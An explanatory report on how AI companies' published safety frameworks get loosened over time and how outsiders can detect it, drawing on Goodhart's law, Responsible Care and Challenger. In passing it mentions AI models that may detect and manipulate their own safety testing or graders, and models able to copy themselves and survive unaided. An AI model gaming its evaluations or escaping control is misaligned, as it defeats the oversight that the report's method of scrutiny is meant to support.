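# How AI companies' voluntary safety criteria get relaxed, and how outsiders can tell

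## What safety frameworks promise, and why a criterion is only a proxy for safety

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company states which model abilities it would treat as dangerous and what it will do when a model acquires one. These policies cover large-scale dangers, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. Companies began publishing them in 2023, before any law required it. Each company tests its own models against its framework and decides when to rewrite it. An outsider who wants to rely on a framework therefore has to judge whether the company follows it and whether the company has loosened it since making the promise.

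### The if-then form

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise. If a model reaches capability X before safeguard Y is in place, the company will withhold the model or halt its training until Y is ready. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, calls such promises "conditional, or if-then, commitments".

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May 2025 contains a full example. Capability X was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To judge this, Anthropic compared what such people could achieve with full access to the model, some funding and up to a year of work against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Safeguard Y was a package called ASL-3, for AI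 Safety Level 3. It had to make the model resist persistent attempts at misuse. It also had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it, against theft by criminals, terrorist groups and most other non-state attackers.

If Anthropic could not put ASL-3 in place at once, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve stopgaps that gave the same level of assurance. If stopgaps were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where theft was the worry, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model of equal or greater ability until the security half of ASL-3 was ready. When Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

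Companies do sometimes pause training. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its monitoring and the security of its research systems. It did so because of a security incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the highest cybersecurity threshold in its framework. Anthropic had dropped its general commitment to pause six months earlier.

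### Who writes, applies and amends the criteria

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it described as "a living document". Google DeepMind dates the first version of *The Frontier Safety Framework* to 17 May 2024. That month, sixteen companies promised at a government summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had proposed such frameworks in 2023, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), among them those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Nine of the twelve had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve had provisions for their own revision.

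Each company words its own criteria, and small differences in wording change where a threshold falls. OpenAI asks how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's 2025 policy used a 2023 baseline. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so help that an attacker could get elsewhere counts for less.

The company also applies the criteria. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was below a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. The officer also interpreted unclear passages. The two proposed amendments, and the board of directors approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to provide outside oversight. The amendment procedure is the same in the July 2026 version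 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and log the changes, but nobody outside the company's own structure has to approve them. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers still define the thresholds.

### Goodhart's law

Every safety criterion measures safety indirectly. A company wants to know how likely its model is to contribute to a catastrophe, but it can only observe things like the model's score on a set of biology questions or how often hired testers get past a filter. The score is a proxy for a capability, which is itself a proxy for danger. Anthropic acknowledged some of this in footnotes to its 2025 policy, where it wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for weapons and that the comparison with 2023 was hard to make in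 practice.

The economist Charles Goodhart identified a problem with relying on proxies in 1975, when he observed in writing about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

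*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a metric can fail to track the goal it stands for. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal G but can only observe a metric M, and so permits anything for which M reaches a threshold c. A safety framework fits this description, with the evaluation as M and the pass mark as c.

The regressional variant needs no misconduct at all. Anyone who selects for a high score selects partly for true quality and partly for lucky error. Suppose a safety test gives

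M = G + E,

where G is the model's true safety and E is the error of the test. Let the two be independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. A model scores 10. Since G and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, each accounts on average for half of the total, so the expected true safety is 5. For unequal variances the rule is

expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)).

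With a more precise test, whose error variance is a quarter of the variance in true safety, a model that scores 10 has an expected true safety of 8. With a poor test, whose error variance is four times the variance in true safety, the expected value is only 2. True safety also varies around the expected value. If G and E each have a standard deviation of 5, a model that scores 10 still has about an 8 percent chance of being less safe than the average model. The same problem arises when a company compares ten versions of a misuse filter and releases the one with the best score, because that version is probably good but luck probably also raised its score.

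An evaluator who knows the size of the errors can discount the score, so *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of reasoning agents, ranks this variant as the easiest to beat. A higher score also still predicts a better result than a lower one, but that depends on the normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* repeats the calculation with errors that are usually small and occasionally enormous. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, a higher score among the highest scorers predicts a worse result.

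In the extremal variant, the proxy works over the range where people first checked it and fails beyond that range. Anthropic's quick biology tests come close to this. While models failed the tests, that was good evidence that they could not help anyone build a weapon. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the tests, and Anthropic reported that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It could not argue strongly that the risk was high either, because passing a quick test does not show that a model can get a novice through the laboratory work. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models arrive before such studies finish. General progress, without any cheating, had moved the models beyond the range where the tests were informative.

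Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't help them learn. An AI company would do the equivalent if it trained a model to refuse questions about pathogens and then took the refusals as proof that the model lacked the knowledge. The score would improve, but the knowledge would remain in the weights, and anyone who stole the weights could remove the refusals and use it. Anthropic's 2025 policy guarded against this error by requiring tests on versions of the model without the safety training that could hide its abilities.

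The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own aims. The standard example is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, where officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. With AI, the other agent could be the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the effects of training a language model hard against an automatic grader, set this variant aside on the grounds that its models were too weak to manipulate the grader on purpose. By July 2026, Anthropic was declining to guarantee how its systems would fare, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

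The other agent can also be human. When a company finds that a model has crossed a threshold, its framework imposes heavy burdens, which gives people in the company a reason not to make that finding. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this perverse incentive as one justification for rewriting its policy in 2026.

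It is debatable how much of this Goodhart had in mind. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional case does not feel like something the original law was about, and that any definition that includes it becomes very broad. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, names the adversarial case as the main mechanism behind the original law. That emphasis seems right for safety frameworks. Better tests reduce measurement error, but people who respond to a rule because it burdens them will go on responding to the next version of it.

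### Gaming a criterion and changing it

In all four of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants, the regulator picks the metric and the threshold at the start, and the failures happen while both stay the same. A company that writes its own framework can also lower the threshold, replace the metric, or rewrite what has to happen when a model reaches the threshold.

A company can game a safety criterion, by satisfying it without becoming safer, or change it, by altering what counts as satisfying it. In the same way, a school games an exam when it drills pupils on past papers and changes it when it lowers the pass mark. The classic statements of Goodhart's law mostly describe gaming, but companies have also often changed the criteria in their safety frameworks. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind issued four between May 2024 and April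 2026. Changes are also much easier for outsiders to study, because anyone can compare the old and new texts, whereas gaming takes place in training runs and test set-ups that few people see.

Goodhart's law still applies to these changes from an outsider's point of view. Customers, governments and employees cannot inspect a model, so they treat "this company meets its own safety criteria" as a sign that the model is safe, and that sign is itself a proxy. Once the company has a stake in displaying it, the company can keep doing so either by making the model safer or by making the criteria easier to meet. Each time it eases the criteria, it weakens the link between meeting them and being safe, which is the collapse that Goodhart described. This resembles the case of the teacher who changes the grades. Manheim and Garrabrant note in passing that they would classify that case differently if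 the teacher were the one being regulated, and here the company both sets the criteria and is judged by them.

The analogy with Goodhart's law is imperfect in other ways. Goodhart described a statistical relation that breaks down under pressure, often without anyone intending it, whereas companies rewrite their frameworks deliberately. Identifiable people propose the change, a board approves it, and they may have good reasons. Goodhart's law is also a reason to change criteria, because a proxy that has stopped tracking its goal should be dropped. A company that had promised never to change its biology tests would now be relying on tests that its own staff consider inconclusive. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from the mere fact that a criterion changed. Commercial and competitive pressure gives companies reasons to prefer looser text. To judge whether a company made a particular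 change because of that pressure, outsiders need to look at what the change permits and what evidence came with it.

### Relaxation, correction and quiet change

A relaxation is a change that lets the company do something the earlier criterion would have forbidden or delayed, without evidence that the risk is lower. A correction is a change that makes a criterion track the danger better, and it can make the criterion stricter or looser. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes an April 2026 revision that raised the company's security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. If those are the likely thieves, the stricter rule is a correction. Removing a threshold would also be a correction if the threshold were triggered whenever a model recited facts available in any university library. The company could then release models it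 had been holding back without making anyone less safe.

Companies tend to present their amendments as corrections. Anthropic (2026), in its online list of policy versions, explained that it revised one weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". That is almost the definition of a correction, but the claim still needs evidence. A single rewrite can also contain both corrections and relaxations, so the labels apply to individual criteria and seldom to a whole version. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 revision, found the new structure more sensible than the old, but also found that the document was not much of a commitment because the sections on safeguards generally left out how sure the company had to be that they worked.

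A quiet change is one that the company doesn't announce, or that it discloses in a way that hides the effect from an ordinary reader. For example, a company might remove a required test in a release it describes as "edits for clarity". The term refers to disclosure, not to whether the rule became looser, so it includes unannounced corrections and excludes relaxations that the company discloses clearly.

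In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of evaluations from the three months set in its 2023 policy to six. It recorded the extension in its change log and explained that the three-month schedule had pushed staff to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. It also disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late under the old rule. Anthropic kept another trigger for testing, a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines the computation spent on training with improvements in method. The disclosure is hard to fault. But if a model gained ability through five months of refinement after its initial training, without reaching the compute trigger, the old policy would have required a new evaluation and the new one would not yet. One careful test every six months might catch more than two hurried ones, and comparing the two schedules on the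 same models would help to show whether it does. Anthropic's explanation included no such comparison, and no argument that models had begun to acquire dangerous abilities more slowly.

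## Why stated criteria loosen over time

Criteria can loosen even when nobody at a company means to weaken them. Six mechanisms contribute to loosening, and several can act on the same clause at once. Each leaves traces outsiders can look for, although most of these also have innocent explanations.

### A promise costs little until it binds

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It had no such models at the time, so the promise was easy to keep, and it immediately reassured customers, job applicants and legislators. The promise would become harder to keep later, when a model reached a threshold and the company had far more revenue to lose.

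Stated criteria can loosen because of what economists call time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best when someone makes it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose a promise brings a company a benefit B when it is made, and keeping it will cost C if a model reaches the threshold, which the company expects with probability p. The company gains by promising if B is greater than p × C. With B = 10, C = 50 and p = 0.1, the expected cost is only 5, so the company promises. Once a model reaches the threshold, p is 1 and the company has already received the benefit. Even if its leaders are as sincere as before, the company now compares a cost of 50 with whatever it would lose in reputation by breaking the promise.

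Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original policy and later led its rewriting. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher for the campaign group The Midas Project, quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. He also defended the rewriting, arguing that a promise made years ahead can commit a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety.

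If this mechanism is at work, changes to a clause should cluster in the months before it would bind, while clauses about more distant dangers stay strict. But a company also learns most about a threshold as its models approach it, so honest corrections would cluster then too. It helps to check whether the company changed the threshold or the response it promised on reaching it. New knowledge about a danger is a good reason to redefine the threshold, but less often a reason to keep the threshold and drop the promised response.

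### Rivals who keep going raise the price of stopping

A company that pauses for three months to keep a safety promise may lose customers and researchers to rivals that continue. The pause also does less good, because a rival may release an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Even a company that cared nothing for profit would have to consider this second effect, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which concern led a company to relax its criteria.

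Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave *TIME* this kind of reason when the company dropped its general commitment to pause. Gallagher reports him saying that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The argument is weaker the larger the company's lead. A developer a year ahead of its rivals could stop for three months and no comparable model would appear. A developer level with three others would achieve much less by stopping alone, unless its example persuaded them to stop or governments to act.

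The clearest sign that competition has loosened a rule is that the company justifies the change by what other developers are doing and offers no new evidence about its own models. Some companies have written this reasoning into their frameworks as competitor clauses.

### Investors against recruits

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made the pessimistic case in July 2024, starting with funding. Only the largest technology companies and, to a lesser extent, big investors can supply the money needed to train a leading model. Hermle and Leicht argued that these backers expect a return and would not spend billions on a model that its developer might withhold on safety grounds. They concluded that a company that took its safety promises that seriously would lose its funding to one that did not.

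To show the backers' power, Hermle and Leicht pointed to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft, the main backer, nearly took over most of OpenAI's staff and computing power, and Altman returned. Finally, they argued that companies faced no outside pressure to keep their policies, since no one could compel a company to follow its policy and Meta had suffered no visible harm from having none. They concluded that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher quotes this line as a prediction that came true.

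The premise about money is the strongest. The premise about backers is weaker, because investors funded OpenAI while it capped their profits, and they funded Anthropic, a public benefit corporation whose directors can legally weigh the public good against profit. The Altman affair showed that a backer could defeat a board, but the board was not enforcing a safety threshold at the time. The premise about outside enforcement is out of date, since Meta now has a safety framework and California law requires large developers to comply with theirs.

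"Easily" is also too strong, since Anthropic kept its general commitment to pause for nearly two and a half years. In May 2025 it put its ASL-3 safeguards into force, and Karnofsky believes it would not have built such strong defences against misuse without the policy. But for the next level of safeguards, he saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed thieves in the time available except by halting development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. This history suggests a narrower claim than Hermle and Leicht's, that a company may keep criteria that take substantial effort to meet but drop those it can meet only by stopping development for a long time. OpenAI's two-week halt in 2026 is consistent with that, though two companies are a small sample.

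Competition can also make companies stricter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei acknowledges that the race to the bottom driven by commercial competition is also "very real".

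He has an interest in believing this, but he has also watched thousands of people choose between employers, and skilled researchers are scarce enough for their preferences to matter. However, recruits reward a practice when they choose a job, while a commitment to pause proves its worth only years later. The race to the top can therefore help explain why frameworks spread so quickly after 2023, but it doesn't show that companies will keep the clauses that restrict them most. The race could even reverse, since rivals lose a reason to match a strict clause when the company that adopted it first drops it.

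The disagreement depends on whether recruits and customers punish a relaxation as readily as they reward a promise. Amodei's view of the incentives would be supported if more applicants turned Anthropic down after February 2026. A company could publish such figures. Amodei doesn't rely on the race to the top alone, since the same essay proposes legislation, including speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI.

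### Responsible Care

Concern for reputation has led companies to adopt voluntary rules before, and in one case researchers had ten years of measurements to judge the result by. The share of the public with a favourable view of the American chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Opinion worsened especially after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Under its codes, firms had to reduce waste but could decide by how much. Firms graded their own progress, and the association expelled none for falling short.

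In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether membership made firms cleaner. They used emissions reports that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had filed with the federal government for 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size, its branch of the industry and the year, and treated emissions above the prediction as poor performance.

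Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, largely because few firms had joined or left, which left little data for the comparison. They were more confident that membership hadn't helped than that it had done harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement even if it had done no better than other firms.

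King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions. Membership gave firms respectability whether or not they made an effort, and it made good and bad performers harder to tell apart. They contrasted the programme with self-regulation in the American nuclear industry, which an earlier scholar had judged highly successful. Fewer companies took part there, regulation limited economic competition among them, and a federal regulator could punish those that fell short.

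The chemical industry later strengthened its programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King described newer research suggesting that the changes had worked, as members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated.

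The study shows that firms can sign up to voluntary rules without behaving better than firms that don't. It did not measure whether the rules themselves got looser. Many AI frameworks are stronger than Responsible Care because they name thresholds and consequences, while the chemical codes mostly prescribed activities. But King and Lenox could check firms against a public record of emissions, and no government publishes a comparable record of how dangerous each AI model is. Reputation also works differently, because the public blamed chemical companies as a group, while AI companies publish separate frameworks and can compete on them. That favours Amodei's argument, as long as outsiders can tell a strict framework from a lax one.

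### Whoever gains from a reading gets to choose it

When a clause in a safety framework is unclear, the company that wrote it also decides what it means. Courts often treat insurance policies the opposite way, reading an ambiguous policy against the insurer because the insurer wrote it and could have been clearer.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi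 Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the text was not ambiguous. Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depend on a finding that OpenAI can't reliably make.

Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", and the word "material" leaves Google room to decide which updates qualify. Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google answered that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said that it had also carried out additional safety evaluations.

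A criterion with a precise number can still loosen if it is open to dispute which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI, the maker of the Grok models, committed not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. One result just under a limit could be chance, but a series of them would suggest that the company was aiming only to stay under it.

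Someone has to interpret a safety framework, because its drafters can't foresee every model. It is worrying when a company first states an interpretation alongside a release that depends on it, especially if the company then amends the text to match. A company could guard against the suspicion that it chose an interpretation to justify a release by publishing its interpretations in advance, including unfavorable ones.

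### When tests stop telling models apart

Tests get worse at telling models apart as the models improve. If two models score 30 and 60 on a 100-question test, the gap is more than four times its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it, so the second model is almost certainly better. If two later models score 96 and 98, the gap is smaller than its standard error, and the test can't show which model is more capable, even if only one of them could guide a novice through laboratory work. The company must then either build a harder test, which may take months, or ask experts for their judgement, which it can do straight away.

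Anthropic's biology tests stopped being useful in this way. Relying on judgement instead does not always make a criterion looser, but it does make it harder to check. Biologists may notice dangers that a quiz misses, and a company that assumes the worst once its tests stop being useful becomes stricter, as Anthropic did when it adopted ASL-3 without proof that its model was dangerous. Anyone who sees a score and a pass mark can tell whether the company followed its rule, but outsiders may never learn that some of the company's experts disagreed. Those experts are also under the pressure that Karnofsky described.

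The company also has little reason to hurry to develop a better test, because a clear result might oblige it to act. Leicht's *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy* lists structural incentives that favour less helpful evaluations among the main threats to AI evaluation.

Outsiders can track this mechanism by counting the numerical pass marks in each version of a framework and noting where phrases such as "we judge" have replaced them. The change is easier to trust if the company says who made the judgement, what evidence would have reversed it, and whether anyone dissented.

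### Errors that hurt the company get fixed first

Even an honest company will hear about criteria that are too strict sooner and more often than about criteria that are too lax. A chemist may complain the same day a filter blocks a legitimate question, and a product team will ask why its launch was delayed. A criterion that is too lax may draw no complaint until something goes wrong, and perhaps not even then, if nobody traces the harm back to the model.

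A hypothetical calculation shows how this could add up, though its numbers are not estimates of any company's behaviour. Suppose that each time a company reviews its framework, it finds one genuine error and proposes a change to correct it. The proposed changes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, where positive numbers loosen the criterion and negative numbers tighten it, so proposals in the two directions are equally common and, on average, equally large. The company adopts all the loosening proposals and 30 percent of the tightening ones.

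For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the positive half contributes σ / √(2π) to the average, which here is 10 / 2.507 = 3.99. The negative half would contribute −3.99, but only 30 percent of it gets through. The expected change per review is

3.99 − 0.3 × 3.99 = 0.7 × 3.99 ≈ 2.8 points.

After eight reviews, the criterion will have loosened by about 22 points on average, more than twice the standard deviation of a single proposal. Every change the company adopted was well founded, and the drift comes entirely from the equally well-founded tightening changes it left out. If it adopted 70 percent of all the tightening changes, the expected drift would fall to about 10 points, and if it adopted all of them, the expected drift would be zero.

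An outsider would see about five adopted changes over the eight reviews, typically four that loosened the criterion and one that tightened it. The company could defend each one well. The count would not prove bias, because a company that treated both kinds of proposal alike would still make at least four loosening changes out of five about 19 percent of the time. The biased procedure would also leave the criterion no looser than it started in roughly one case in seven.

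The best evidence would be the proposals a company rejected, but outsiders rarely see them. They can instead list the weaknesses critics have pointed out in a framework and compare how long the company takes to fix those that made it too strict and those that made it too lax. Anthropic eased a burden on its own staff by lengthening the interval between evaluations, but Google DeepMind's stricter security standard shows that companies sometimes make corrections that burden them. Publication can also help. According to Karnofsky, when Anthropic's staff considered changing its misuse filters, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update of a published report.

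### Each accepted exception becomes the new normal

Criteria can loosen when an organisation grants an exception and nothing bad happens, because people then compare the next case with the exception instead of the original rule. The best-known example comes from NASA, whose space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected the gas to reach the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one. A year later, NASA managers accepted that the second ring in a joint might not work as a backup to the first. NASA's rules required a backup, so in March 1983 officials waived that requirement for this joint.

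More damage followed in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. NASA accepted this margin as a reason to keep flying. In June 1985, inspectors found that a ring from a joint in a booster's nozzle had lost 0.171 inches, and concluded that it had never sealed. NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, but the booster project's manager waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. The joint that failed on that flight was a different type, for which NASA had recorded no such constraint.

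The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and Thiokol responded to mounting damage by increasing "the amount of damage considered 'acceptable'". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the criteria for approving flights "often develop a gradually decreasing strictness". He wrote that people accepted a risk because the shuttle had flown with the same risk before and survived.

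A run of successes is weak evidence of safety. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Shuttles had flown 24 successful missions before Challenger was lost. A run that long had a 79 percent chance of happening if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were right, so it gave very little reason to prefer the managers' figure.

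The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance. *The Challenger Launch Decision* rejects the idea that managers knowingly broke the rules and describes an "incremental descent into poor judgment". *System Effects*, a later chapter by Vaughan, explains why NASA did not recognise the warnings. Sometimes a flight without damage followed one with damage, which suggested that engineers had fixed the problem. Other damage was so unusual that nobody expected it to recur, and eventually damage became so common that it looked normal. NASA stopped flights for clear threats, but under schedule and budget pressure it did not stop them to investigate ambiguous ones. Its internal safety staff depended on the organisation they oversaw for money and information.

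After the accident NASA replaced managers and rewrote procedures, but it did not give its new safety office the direct authority the commission had recommended. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to damage from falling foam, a problem it had also come to accept over many flights. An AI company that relies on its own staff to find reasons for delay has a similar weakness.

NASA recovered its boosters and measured the damage to a thousandth of an inch, whereas an AI company that releases a model without a disaster learns little about how close it came to one. Leicht names "normalization of inaction" as another threat to AI evaluations. If a company publishes a worrying result, releases the model anyway, and nothing happens, the next worrying result will look more ordinary.

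The parallel with Challenger is weaker when an AI company openly announces a rewrite of its policy, because its directors know they are voting to change it, whereas NASA's engineers did not notice how far their standard had moved. The Challenger case is more relevant to the waivers, exemptions and interpretations that accumulate between versions, such as xAI's exemption for its coding model. Hindsight also makes the comparison look stronger than it is, because commissions are not appointed to study organisations whose exceptions turned out to be right.

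Outsiders can look for this mechanism in release documents. There, a company may defend a decision by comparing the new model with the original threshold or by noting that it treated the previous model the same way. If it gives only the second reason, it is using precedent in place of the threshold.

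## How to record promises, classify changes and weigh the signs

Most of these traces show up only when someone compares a company's current wording with its older wording. An outsider can do that with a web browser and a spreadsheet. The steps are to collect the documents, split them into single promises, classify each change, and judge how far the changes point to commercial or competitive pressure. The main example is a promise that Anthropic made in 2023 and abandoned in two stages by March 2025.

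### Collecting the versions

The observer should save every version of a framework, along with the changelog inside it, the company's summary on its website, the redline and any announcement, because a company may describe the same change differently in each. The observer should label each file with the date the version took effect and the date the file was saved.

Saved copies matter because companies overwrite their pages. In May 2026 Anthropic listed eight versions on its policy page, and by mid-August it had added a ninth version and a Risk Report. Reports on individual models change too. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) published the system card for Claude Opus 4, a long report on the model's abilities and test results, and on 2 September it corrected some of the figures. It logged the correction at the front of the document, but anyone who had quoted the May figures would need the May copy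 to show their source.

Anthropic provides redlines for five of its eight updates. It lists none for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0, two of which were extensive rewrites, so observers have to compare those texts themselves. A redline normally covers only two neighbouring versions. If a company weakens a promise in one version and deletes the rest in the next, neither redline shows the whole loss, so comparing the newest text with the oldest also helps.

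### Recording one promise at a time

Each row of the spreadsheet should hold a single promise, with eight fields:

- who acts
- the trigger, meaning the event that brings the promise into force
- the measurement by which the company judges whether that event has happened
- the level at which it counts as having happened
- the consequence, including any deadline
- the exceptions
- who decides
- the strength of the verb

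The verb should have its own field in the record because a company can weaken a promise by changing only the verb. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that it "will publish" a Risk Report every three to six months, which is a firm promise. It "will aim to minimize" what it removes from the public version, which commits it only to trying. It "expect[s]" to keep meeting its own recommendations on simpler weapons but says it cannot guarantee this, and it describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". The policy also contains many sentences about what "a frontier developer should" do, which are recommendations to the industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. When a sentence contains two verbs, the observer should record the weaker one.

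### A promise about the next safety level

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it did not know what tests or safeguards much stronger models would need. It therefore defined only ASL-2, for the models of the day, and ASL-3, for the next level of risk. It promised to define the ASL-4 evaluations "before we first train ASL-3 models", the ASL-5 evaluations before it trained ASL-4 models, and so on. Anthropic relied on this promise to answer the objection that the policy was unfinished, since it meant that rules would always exist for the next model.

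Anthropic stated the promise in four places, with different wording. It promised in the introduction to "define ASL-4", and a footnote explained that such a label referred mainly to safety measures. The list of commitments mentioned only evaluations. In a summary table and the section on ASL-3, Anthropic promised to define both the dangerous capabilities and the "warning sign" evaluations, which are tests meant to be triggered before a model becomes dangerous. The ASL-3 section also listed this work among the measures Anthropic had to have ready before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic would pause training if a model triggered the ASL-3 tests before those measures were ready.

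Anthropic replaced this wording in October 2024, and Anthropic replaced it again in March 2025. The fields show what happened to it.

| Field | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 2.1, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Trigger | A model sets off the ASL-3 tests | A model needs ASL-3 safeguards | A model needs a new set of safeguards |
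| Measurement | Tests specified in advance | A written case that the model is far enough below the threshold | As in version 2.0 |
| Level | 50 percent success on listed autonomy tasks, or a substantial rise in the risk of misuse | Anthropic cannot make that case | As in version 2.0 |
| Consequence | Define ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign tests before training continues | Add ASL-4 thresholds to the policy; assess the model against them before release | Add any thresholds for which the new safeguards would be too weak; assess the model against them before release |
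| Exceptions | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI programme | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | As in version 2.0 |
| Who decides | The board approves new definitions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge the model; the board approves new thresholds | As in version 2.0 |
| Verb | "commit to" | "will" | "will" |

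The consequence row changed most. The deadline, which fell during training in 2023, moved to before release in October 2024, and Anthropic no longer had to write the next level's tests into its policy.

### Classifying each change

After comparing two versions, the observer can sort each difference into one or more types. The cumulative changelog in Anthropic's July 2026 policy has examples of most of these types.

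| Type of change | Example from Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| Level moved | The interval between full rounds of tests grew from three months to six (2.0) |
| Term redefined | "ASL" came to mean only safeguards, where it had also described models (2.0) |
| Test dropped | A written case replaced tests specified in advance (2.0) |
| Safeguard's scope narrowed | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders (2.2) |
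| Automatic trigger turned into a review | The ability of a model to copy itself and survive unaided now led to more testing instead of stronger safeguards (2.0) |
| Consequence removed | The general commitment to pause ended (3.0) |
| Exception added | Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them (2.0) |
| Decision-maker changed | The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained a veto over the choice of outside reviewers (3.2) |
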